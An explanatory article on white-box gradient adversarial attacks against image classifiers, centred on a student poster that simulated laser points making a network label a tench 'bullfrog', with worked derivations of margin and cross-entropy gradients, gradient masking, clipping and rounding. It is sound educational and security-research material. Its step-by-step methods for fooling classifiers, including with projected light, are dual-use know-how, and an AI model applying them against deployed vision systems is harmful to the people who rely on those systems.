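# White-box gradient attacks on image classifiers, and their simulation with light of a single wavelength

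## What is a white-box gradient attack, and what happened to the tench?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label for it, such as the name of an animal. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that the label comes out wrong, and the perturbation is the changed image minus the original. In a white-box gradient attack, the attacker has full access to the classifier's inner workings and uses them to calculate the most damaging alteration. The literature on such attacks on digital images is very large, and most of it dates from after 2013. Far fewer researchers have studied attacks in which the attacker can only add light of a single wavelength, such as light from a laser.

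*Using Fourier Optics to Perform Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers*, a 2024 student poster by Evan Marcinkevage at Penn State, gives a small example of this restricted attack. Marcinkevage started with an image of a tench, a freshwater fish, and a neural network, the layered kind of program behind most modern image classifiers. Marcinkevage then used back-propagation, which works backward through the network's calculation to find how strongly each input affects the result, to find where points of laser light would have to fall to make the label wrong. With simulated points in those places, the network labelled the fish "bullfrog".

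The simulation was one step towards an optical system that would project the pattern onto the object. A homography, a geometric correction, accounts for the different angles of the camera and the laser. The Gerchberg-Saxton algorithm then calculates how a spatial light modulator, a device that changes the phase or brightness of light point by point, must shape the beam. The optical part did not yet work as intended because of unwanted mirrored "ghost beams", so the classifier labelled the tench as a frog only in simulation.

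The written record of the result consists of one picture and one sentence saying that single-wavelength versions of traditional white-box attacks succeed in simulation. Marcinkevage does not name the classifier, the wavelength or the number of points, and gives no success rate. It is also unclear whether bullfrog was the intended label. A standard ImageNet network is a fair guess for the classifier, because tench and bullfrog are both among the thousand categories of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers train and compare most image classifiers, but repeating the experiment would require more detail. A single success shows that the attack can work but, without a count of failures, not how often. The most closely related published work is a conference paper listed by Penn State, *Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers*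 (2025), which describes a method for placing the added light according to the laser's wavelength.

In this field's famous example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled "panda". They used the fast gradient sign method, their own one-step technique, to move its pixel values up or down by 0.007. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats the classifier's confidence figures, which were 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. The two pictures look the same to a human. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call the panda a canonical example and note that its perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of a pixel's range, too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG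 file to store. So the panda as first shown, like the tench, existed only in the computer's memory. But Goodfellow and colleagues also ran their method over whole test sets and reported error rates, while there are no comparable results for the tench.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, each from 0 to 255, which programmers usually divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. The attacker can treat these values as one vector, $x$, and change any of them.

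The classifier is a function of that vector. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, another survey of the same name, write it as $f(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training has fixed, most of which are weights. In a neural network, the function is a chain of simpler functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function to the result.

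The last layer produces a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$, and the label is the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The label is correct while the margin is positive. An attacker tries to push the margin below zero, which makes the label wrong.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which one can read as probabilities:

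$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Information Security and Privacy in the Digital World* (2024) lists GoogLeNet's five highest confidences for an unaltered photograph of a tench: tench 0.9826, coho 0.0075, barracouta 0.0034, goldfish 0.0008 and gar 0.0005. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to $e$ raised to the difference of their logits, so the tench logit exceeded the coho logit by the natural logarithm of 0.9826/0.0075, about 4.9. For a tiger shark in the same set, the correct class got 0.3484 and platypus 0.1978, a logit difference of less than 0.6, so a much smaller change in the logits would have switched the label to platypus. Bullfrog is not in the tench's top five, so its probability was no higher than the gar's, and its logit was at least about 7.5 below that of tench. The poster may rest on another photograph and another network, but an attack that gets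 a tench like this one classified as a bullfrog has to close a gap of about that size and also raise bullfrog above all the other fish.

Training needs a single number for how wrong the classifier is on a given image, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. For the tench above the loss is 0.018, close to the ideal of zero. For the panda it was 0.55 before the attack. Afterwards "gibbon" had 99.3%, which left "panda" at most 0.7%, and the loss was at least 4.96.

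A gradient is a list of rates of change, one for each number that can vary. During training, the programmer keeps the images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient attack uses the same loss and back-propagation, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker needs the input gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss (or the margin) changes as each pixel value changes.

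### How large is a perturbation?

Experimenters set a budget, the largest perturbation an attack may use, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace the picture of a tench with a photograph of a bullfrog. The size of a perturbation depends on the measure, and Serban and colleagues list three that this literature uses. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_0$ is the number of entries that differ, which for images corresponds to the number of pixels changed.

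They can give very different results. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and one change is a faint shift across a whole colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, while another is a few bright points. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Measure | 0.007 added to or taken from every value | 1 added to one colour value in each of 7 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single change ($L_\infty$) | 0.007 | 1 |
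| Euclidean length ($L_2$) | 2.72 | 2.65 |
| Pixels changed ($L_0$) | 50,176 | 7 |

The two perturbations have nearly the same Euclidean length. The second one's largest single change is more than a hundred times bigger, but it changes thousands of times fewer pixels. The panda's perturbation is of the first kind. Separate laser points are closer to the second, so a limit on the number of changed pixels suits them better than a limit on the largest change.

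An adversarial example does not have to be imperceptible to people. Elsayed and colleagues call the belief that it does a common misunderstanding. They count a label as a mistake if it differs from the one people gave the clean image, assuming that the perturbation doesn't change what the picture shows. Serban and colleagues go further and argue that small and large perturbations have the same impact on security, because a machine cannot distinguish between them. This is right where no person looks at the images, since a visible laser dot on a fish can then do as much harm as an invisible perturbation to a picture of a panda. The main reason to keep perturbation budgets small is scientific. When a smaller change flips a label, the failure is more surprising, and it is easier to be sure that the correct label has stayed the same.

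### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants

A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights, which is enough to compute gradients. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) assume that a "perfect-knowledge" attacker also knows the training data, though computing an input gradient doesn't require that data. They defend the white-box assumption as a worst case that shows how far a classifier's performance can fall, since attackers who know less should do no better.

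Black-box attackers have no access to the weights and must learn from the classifier's answers. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) separates score-based attacks, in which the attacker receives confidence values, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker receives only the label. Attackers can also train a substitute model, run a white-box gradient attack on it, and try the resulting image on the real target. This often works because adversarial examples made for one network tend to mislead others. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows that the inputs are pixels and, if the task is to tell animals apart, that the training pictures showed animals.

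The white-box assumption is the easiest one to doubt in the tench example. Marcinkevage acknowledges that an attacker will very rarely have access to the target's network, and names attacks without such access as the next step, in the hope that most convolutional networks (the usual design for images) extract features in similar ways. The poster's two advisors had already worked on attacks of that kind. *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (Hodes, Blose and Kane, 2024) reports average success rates between 32% and 63%, depending on the size, shape, number and strength of the altered regions, and includes a check of the method on a physical setup. Those rates are for a different attack, so they don't show how well the white-box attack works.

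Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss of the correct class and accepts whatever comes out. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label beforehand and lowers the loss computed for that label instead. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats the first as a special case of the second, with a whole set of acceptable targets. (Some of the literature uses other words. Biggio and Roli speak of error-generic and error-specific attacks, and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular samples.)

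*Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows how freely an attacker can choose the target label. In its demonstration, a small change to a photograph of a golden retriever made SqueezeNet, an 18-layer ImageNet network, classify it as "cabbage butterfly". The attack used standard demonstration code, and the only significant edit was changing the target from "great white shark" to "cabbage butterfly". The panda attack was untargeted. Its formula pushed the image away from "panda", and the result happened to be "gibbon". If "bullfrog" was the chosen target for the tench, then light of one wavelength was enough to produce a chosen label. If not, the light only moved the image away from "tench", which is easier.

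### Where the method came from

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a 2013 conference, then used gradient descent against non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks. They altered a handwritten "3" until a simple classifier took it for a "7", and they got malicious PDF files past a linear detector almost every time with as few as 5 to 10 added keywords. Their PDF attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. A laser has the same constraint, because it can brighten a scene but not darken it. In December 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues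 (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended the attack to deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the perturbation of least Euclidean length that would produce a label they had chosen, and in one well-known set of pictures that label was always "ostrich". Many later papers date the field from this work, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) makes the narrower claim that it was the first attack on image classifiers built from deep neural networks.

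## How does back-propagation find the change that flips the class?

A pixel value affects the outputs of the first layer, which affect the outputs of the second, and so on up to the logits and the loss. The chain rule gives the overall rate of change as the product of the rates at each stage. If a hidden value rises twice as fast as the pixel value, and the loss falls by 0.4 for each unit of the hidden value, then the loss falls by 0.8 for each unit of the pixel value. Most pixel values affect the loss through many paths, and the rates for these paths add up.

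### From the loss back to the pixels

Back-propagation computes that sum without following the paths one at a time. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a typical network as a chain of layers of the form

$$a_k = W_k h_{k-1} + b_k, \qquad h_k = \sigma(a_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the image $x$, $W_k$ holds the layer's weights, $b_k$ holds its constants, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The usual choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer normally has no $\sigma$, so its sums are the logits.

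Let $g_k$ be the list of rates at which the loss changes with each entry of $h_k$. The list for the layer below is then

$$g_{k-1} = W_k^\top\left(\sigma'(a_k)\odot g_k\right)$$

The program multiplies each rate by the slope of $\sigma$ at that unit ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit's sum was positive and 0 if it was negative. The program then multiplies by the transposed weights, so the rate for each entry of $h_{k-1}$ sums the contributions from every unit that entry feeds. Repeating these steps down to $g_0$ gives the input gradient.

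The slopes depend on the image, so the program first runs the image forward through the network and keeps the intermediate results. One backward pass then gives the slopes for all the pixel values together. Each step of the gradient attack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Estimating the slopes by changing one pixel value at a time and running the network again would take 150,528 extra forward passes for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

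At each layer of the backward pass, the program can multiply the incoming rates by the layer's inputs to get the gradient for the weights, or by the layer's weights to carry the calculation down to the next layer. Training needs the weight gradients and can stop at the first layer. An attacker ignores those gradients and carries the calculation one stage further, to the pixels. Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, describe this as the input and the parameters switching roles. In the example code for Athitsos's lecture *Gradient Ascent*, the switch takes one extra line, because the TensorFlow library tracks a model's weights by default but must be set to track the image.

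### A worked example

A network with three inputs is small enough to do by hand. The inputs are the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, $x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$. There are two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)$$

The logit for "fish" is $h_1$, and the logit for "frog" is $h_2$. The forward pass gives $h_1 = 1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$ and $h_2 = -0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The label is "fish", with a margin of 0.4.

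The backward pass starts from the margin, $m = h_1 - h_2$, which changes at a rate of 1 with $h_1$ and $-1$ with $h_2$. Both units have positive sums, so both ReLU slopes are 1 and the rates pass through unchanged. Each input then collects its contributions through the weights:

- Red: $1 \times 2 + (-1) \times (-1) = 3$
- Green: $1 \times (-1) + (-1) \times 2 = -3$
- Blue: $1 \times 0 + (-1) \times 1 = -1$

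The margin gradient is therefore $(3, -3, -1)$. To lower the margin, the attacker moves each input against the sign of its entry, decreasing red and increasing green and blue. With a step of 0.06, the pixel becomes $(0.54, 0.46, 0.26)$.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fish logit | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Frog logit | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Margin | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Probability of "fish" | 0.599 | 0.495 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.513 | 0.703 |
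| Label | fish | frog |

The margin falls by exactly the amount the gradient predicts, $0.06 \times (3 + 3 + 1) = 0.42$, because neither unit's sum changes sign and the network is linear as long as that holds. Any step larger than $0.4/7$, or about 0.057, would have been enough if it were the same size for each input. Of the eight ways to move the three inputs up or down by 0.06 each, only this one changes the label.

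### Loss gradient and margin gradient

The example used the margin, but many attacks use the cross-entropy loss, because the code for training already computes it. Substituting the softmax formula into $L = -\log p_y$ gives

$$L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is simply $p_i$. The first term adds $-1$ for the correct class and nothing for the others. So

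$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, a list that programmers call the one-hot label. The gradient at the logits is the probabilities minus the one-hot label, and its entries add up to zero.

In the small network, the probabilities are 0.599 for fish and 0.401 for frog, so the gradient at the logits is $(-0.401, 0.401)$. Sending it back through the weights gives $(-1.204, 1.204, 0.401)$ at the inputs, which is $-0.401$ times the margin gradient. This proportionality holds for any network with two classes. The probability of the correct class is then $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the chain rule gives

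$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x m$$

The gradients of the loss and the margin point in opposite directions, so the same change to the image raises the loss and lowers the margin. The gradients differ only in length, which an attack that uses only their signs ignores. The loss is less convenient for predicting the result because it curves. For the step above, its gradient predicts a rise of 0.169, while the actual rise is 0.190.

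With more than two classes, the directions come apart. Croce and Hein write out the loss gradient for many classes, and since the probabilities add up to 1, it is possible to rearrange it as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same rearrangement. Each wrong class contributes a term that moves the image towards that class, weighted by the class's current probability. The margin gradient contains only the term for the most probable wrong class.

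The GoogLeNet confidences for a photograph of a tench, given earlier, show how uneven these weights can be. The wrong classes share a probability of 0.0174, of which coho has 43%, barracouta 20% and bullfrog less than 3%. Raising the loss on that photograph would therefore push it mainly towards other fish at first. If the poster's network ranked the classes similarly, the bullfrog label fits a targeted attack better than an untargeted one. This is weak evidence, because the ranking may have been different and light of one wavelength cannot follow the gradient freely.

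A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label either. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.98 to 0.40 and spreads the difference evenly over 999 other classes. The loss rises from 0.02 to 0.92, but the label stays the same because every other class has a probability below 0.001. The margin avoids this problem because it falls below zero exactly when the label is wrong. *Strength in Numbers*, a 2018 paper on ensembles of networks, uses the margin as the attack loss for a different reason, because the softmax can hide the gradient when its outputs are very close to 0 or 1.

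### What the attacker optimises

An untargeted attacker with a budget $\epsilon$ looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. To use the margin instead, the attacker minimises $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$. A targeted attacker who has chosen the label $t$ solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, t)$$

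or minimises $\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t$, which is negative once the target has the highest logit.

The gradient of the targeted loss at the logits is the probabilities minus the one-hot label of the *target*. For the GoogLeNet tench with bullfrog as the target, this is almost $-1$ for bullfrog, 0.98 for tench and less than 0.01 for everything else. Descending this loss raises the bullfrog logit and lowers the tench logit at nearly equal rates, while the coho logit has little effect on the loss. At the tench logit, the targeted gradient is more than fifty times larger in magnitude than the untargeted one, which starts at only $-0.0174$ because the classifier already gives tench a probability of about 0.98. The targeted gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds and the target's probability approaches 1.

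Carlini and Wagner compared seven targeted objectives on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Two of them subtract the target's score from the highest score of any other class, but one uses the scores before the softmax (logits) and the other uses the scores after it (probabilities). With randomly chosen targets, the logit version always succeeded and the probability version succeeded 44% of the time. With the hardest target for each image, the success rates were 100% and 18%. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were larger, with an average Euclidean length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit version.

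Probabilities work badly as objectives because the softmax is nearly flat when one class dominates. Another of the seven objectives used the target's probability, and the attack had to multiply it by a constant that averaged a million to make any progress from the original image. That constant was far too large once the image had changed and the slope had grown. Athitsos also increases the target's probability, but rescales the gradient to a length of 1 at every step, which makes up for a small slope unless it is too small for the computer to represent.

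Newer and harder tests also favour the margin. Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps and stays within the budget, on 43 networks trained to resist such attacks. In its most effective standard version, the attack left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin. Croce and Hein's own loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, left 50.47%. But on some networks the plain margin did up to 21% worse than the divided one, and it was never more than 5% better. The divided version is the safer choice when an evaluator can run only one, because multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it.

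### When the gradient is zero or misleading

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the current image, and the computer can represent it only with limited precision. Either limit can lead an attacker to give up too early, and an evaluator who relies on the failed attack will then overestimate the network's resistance. This is called gradient masking.

ReLU units are one reason the gradient can miss a change that flips the class. When a unit's sum is negative, its output and slope are both zero, so no gradient passes back through it. In the small network, the pixel $(0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$ gives the frog unit a sum of $-0.1$, so its output is 0, while the fish logit is 0.7. The margin gradient is $(2, -1, 0)$, with a zero entry for blue. But raising blue alone to 1 turns the frog unit on, brings its logit to 0.8, and changes the label to "frog". An attacker who could add only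 blue light would miss this change by relying on the gradient at the starting point. With blue at 0.25, the unit is already active and the gradient's entry for blue is correct, at $-1$. This is one reason to begin an attack from several slightly different images, as Carlini and Wagner do to avoid poor local solutions. In a large network many other units are active, so the inactive ones usually distort the gradient without removing it altogether.

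The softmax can remove the gradient altogether. The untargeted loss gradient contains the factor $1 - p_y$, which becomes zero when a computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) works out when standard code does this. Its measure of confidence is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits, a difference that is never larger than the ordinary margin. The correct class's gradient rounds to zero once this difference exceeds about 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit number format, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 36.7 in 64-bit. The other classes keep their small gradients until the difference reaches about 88. Between those thresholds, an attack can still use the gradient to raise the wrong logits but not to lower the correct one.

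Barron and colleagues studied training, but attack code usually calls the same functions. Ordinary photographs can come close to these limits. In Athitsos's example, the ImageNet network ResNet50V2 gives a goldfish a probability of 0.99999905. That corresponds to a difference of about 13.9, which is safe in 32-bit arithmetic but far beyond the limit for bf16. The difference for the GoogLeNet tench is about 4.0, which is safe in all three formats.

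A network can also have very large logits by design. Defensive distillation, a training method once proposed as a defence, divides the logits by a constant, such as 100, during training but not when the network is in use. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average in such a network, against 5.8 in an ordinary one, and that the loss gradient was almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Their attack on the logit difference still succeeded on every image. An older attack that used cross-entropy also worked once they divided the logits by 100 again. The fast gradient sign method still failed after this change, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

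Rescaling helps with other networks too. Croce and Hein describe one defended network on which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant. Yu and colleagues rescale the logits separately for each image, dividing them by the gap between the two highest and multiplying by a number $t$. If $t$ is too large, the softmax saturates again, and if it is too small, the scaling itself shrinks the gradient. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to $t/(1 + e^t)$, which is largest at $t \approx 1.28$. Yu and colleagues report stronger attacks with their version than with cross-entropy or the margin on three standard sets of small images.

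An attack cannot always use logits. Some Bayesian networks, which treat their weights as random, average probabilities over many samples of the weights, so the final output has no logits of its own. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, a 2022 study of such models, tested a logit-based loss on two models trained on pictures of clothing. The loss strengthened the attack on one model but had no effect on the attack on the other, a Bayesian network.

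### Preprocessing, clipping and rounding

For most classifiers, a program first resizes the image and shifts and scales its pixel values. These operations are part of the chain, just as the layers are. ResNet50V2, for example, takes values from $-1$ to 1. Converting pixels from a scale of 0 to 1 doubles every difference, so the gradient for the original pixels is twice the gradient for the converted ones, and a change of 0.06 after conversion is a change of only 0.03 in the picture. In the small network, a step of 0.03 lowers the margin to 0.19 and the label stays "fish". The panda's perturbation of 0.007 is also measured after conversion. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that it matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. This is why it can be larger than 1/255 (about 0.004) and still be too small to store.

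Attacking the converted values can also produce an input that no real image or signal could give. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a network at CERN that classifies readings from particle-beam monitors. The program rescales each stretch of readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fills any unused places with zeros. If an attacker changes the rescaled numbers freely, the mean or the filler may no longer be 0, and then no set of readings corresponds to the result. Fink and colleagues therefore put the rescaling in front of the network as a layer, so that back-propagation runs through it to the original readings.

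That works only if the preprocessing has useful slopes. Rounding, for instance, is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. The standard workaround, described in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), is to use the real operation in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. Leaving preprocessing out entirely can make an attack look stronger than it is. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) tested adversarial examples made on one network against other networks, whose average accuracy was 86.16% without their usual preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The difference is small, and a white-box attack on a single network may behave differently.

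Clipping keeps pixel values within the permitted range, but it can leave the attack stuck. If the attack has raised a value to 1.2 and the program clips it to 1 before passing it to the network, a small change to the 1.2 doesn't affect the network's output. The gradient for that value is therefore zero, even if a lower value would be better. Carlini and Wagner avoid this problem by writing each pixel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over $w$. A simpler method is to clip the image itself after each step, but they warn that this can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

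Rounding comes last, when the attacker saves the image. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *DMS* that the formats most commonly used for this work, JPEG, PNG and BMP, store whole numbers, and that some programs round to the nearest one while others drop the fraction or round up. The rounding method can decide which label the network gives. The small network's original pixel is exactly (153, 102, 51) on the 8-bit scale. A step of 0.058 gives (138.21, 116.79, 65.79), which the network labels "frog". Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives (138, 117, 66), which it still labels "frog". Dropping the fractions gives (138, 116, 65), which puts the fish logit ahead again by 1/255.

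Zhu and colleagues use the gradient to decide which way to round each value. Carlini and Wagner round to the nearest whole number. If the attack then fails, they change one pixel value at a time until it works again. This repair never failed in their tests. They say rounding rarely matters when an attack changes pixel values by 10% of their range, but does matter for changes as small as theirs. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also warns that rounding can restore the correct label.

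The surest way to check that the change flips the class is to save the altered image, reload it and run the classifier on it. Athitsos did this with 24 photographs and 11 wrong target classes for each, or 264 attempts in all. ResNet50V2 gave the target label in 239 of them (90.5%). With steps ten times as large, it did so in 259 (98.1%), but the images were visibly noisier.

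## Why is such a small change enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the tiny perturbation to the panda image has a large effect because a colour image has so many pixel values. Tiny changes to each value can add up to a large change in the score, provided that they all push the score the same way.

### Many small effects that add up

Suppose a score depends on the image linearly, $s = w^\top x + b$. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no entry of $\delta$ may be larger than $\epsilon$, the attacker gets the most from each term by giving $\delta_i$ the size $\epsilon$ and the sign of $w_i$. The largest possible shift is

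$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w^\top\delta = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. For a neural network, the input gradient takes the place of $w$, as long as the network is roughly linear around the image.

Take the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, and suppose the margin's average absolute gradient is 0.01, so that taking a typical pixel value all the way from 0 to 1 would change the margin by only a hundredth. If the attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the total shift is

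$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

This is more than the 4.9 that separated tench from coho in the GoogLeNet example. Closing the gap of at least 7.5 between tench and bullfrog would take a change of about 1.3/255, if that difference had gradients of the same size. (The figure of 0.01 is an illustration, not a measurement.)

Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the shift grows with $n$ while the largest single change stays the same. That is true only if the average gradient doesn't shrink as the image grows. If a network took images of twice the height and width but responded to each pixel a quarter as strongly, it would be exactly as easy to fool as the original network. The size of the shift depends on the sum of the absolute gradients, so a large image is vulnerable only if that sum is large.

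The signs matter as much as the number of pixels. If the attacker picks each sign at random instead of using the gradient, most of the effects cancel. With gradients of equal size, the typical shift is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.015, which is smaller than the gradient-sign shift by a factor of $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$. Moving the margin by 5.9 with random signs would typically require changing each value by about 1.5, but the values only range from 0 to 1. The difference between the two shifts is smaller when the gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values. If 1% of the values had a gradient of 1 and the rest had a gradient of 0, the gradient-sign shift would still be 5.9, but the random shift would be about 0.15.

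This is why a classifier can cope with visible camera noise but fail on a much fainter perturbation, and why training on noisy images helps so little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after moving each pixel randomly up or down. It still misclassified 86.2% of their gradient-sign images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

By the same arithmetic, a few points of light would have much less effect. Raising seven colour values by a full 1 would shift the margin by only 0.07 at the average gradient. Points like those on the tench must therefore fall where the gradient is far above average, or change the image so much that the linear estimate no longer applies.

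### Evidence for the linear argument

The clearest example is a classifier that is actually linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction increased the classifier's loss raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits because the original pixels are nearly all black or white.

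Neural networks behaved much like the linear model. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved the image of a "4" along the gradient-sign direction, their network's ten logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples occur only in rare, tiny regions between ordinary images.

The linear view could also explain why different networks make the same mistakes, since classifiers trained on the same task may all resemble the same linear one. When a neural network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A strongly non-linear classifier agreed with the network on 54.3% of the digits that both got wrong. The lower figure fits the explanation, though 54.3% is still a lot of agreement for a model that is supposed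 to work differently.

### How straight is the path to the adversarial example?

The fish-and-frog network of the previous section was exactly linear over the attacker's step because no ReLU unit switched on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) checked whether trained image classifiers are also linear over such a step. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where a network passes from one linear piece to the next along the straight line between two images. They applied it to lines from test images to misclassified gradient-sign versions of those images, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

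Sotoudeh and Thakur found many crossings on the line between an image and its adversarial version, so the two do not lie on the same linear piece. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, lines in the gradient-sign direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as lines in random directions. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for roughly a quarter of the images the gradient-sign line had no more pieces per unit of length than the random one. When they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line, the average error was above 250%.

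Sotoudeh and Thakur refute the strict form of the linear explanation's fundamental assumption, in which the network is a single linear function between the two images. They also show that the gradient changes a great deal between those images. They conclude that they have falsified the assumption. But Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves described the logits as piecewise linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the argument does not need exact linearity.

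For the argument to hold, the *sum* of the effects must be roughly as predicted, which is possible even when the individual gradients change. Errors unrelated to the signs of the perturbation mostly cancel, as random changes to pixels do. Suppose an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, with starting gradients of equal size. If the later gradients differed from these by random errors 2.5 times as large, the predicted shift would typically be off by $2.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 4.5%. Large errors in the gradients therefore need not produce equally large errors in the shift. Real errors need not be random, however, so this calculation doesn't show that the linear estimate is accurate for any particular network.

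Another of their results is harder to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, which makes them more linear than ordinary ones. A network can be both linear and hard to fool if its gradients are small. With an average gradient of 0.001 in the earlier calculation, the shift would be 0.59 instead of 5.9. The calculation is therefore consistent with this result, but linearity alone is a poor explanation because it leaves open why ordinary training produces gradients that add up to so much.

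### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that networks respond to faint patterns because those patterns really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

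$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

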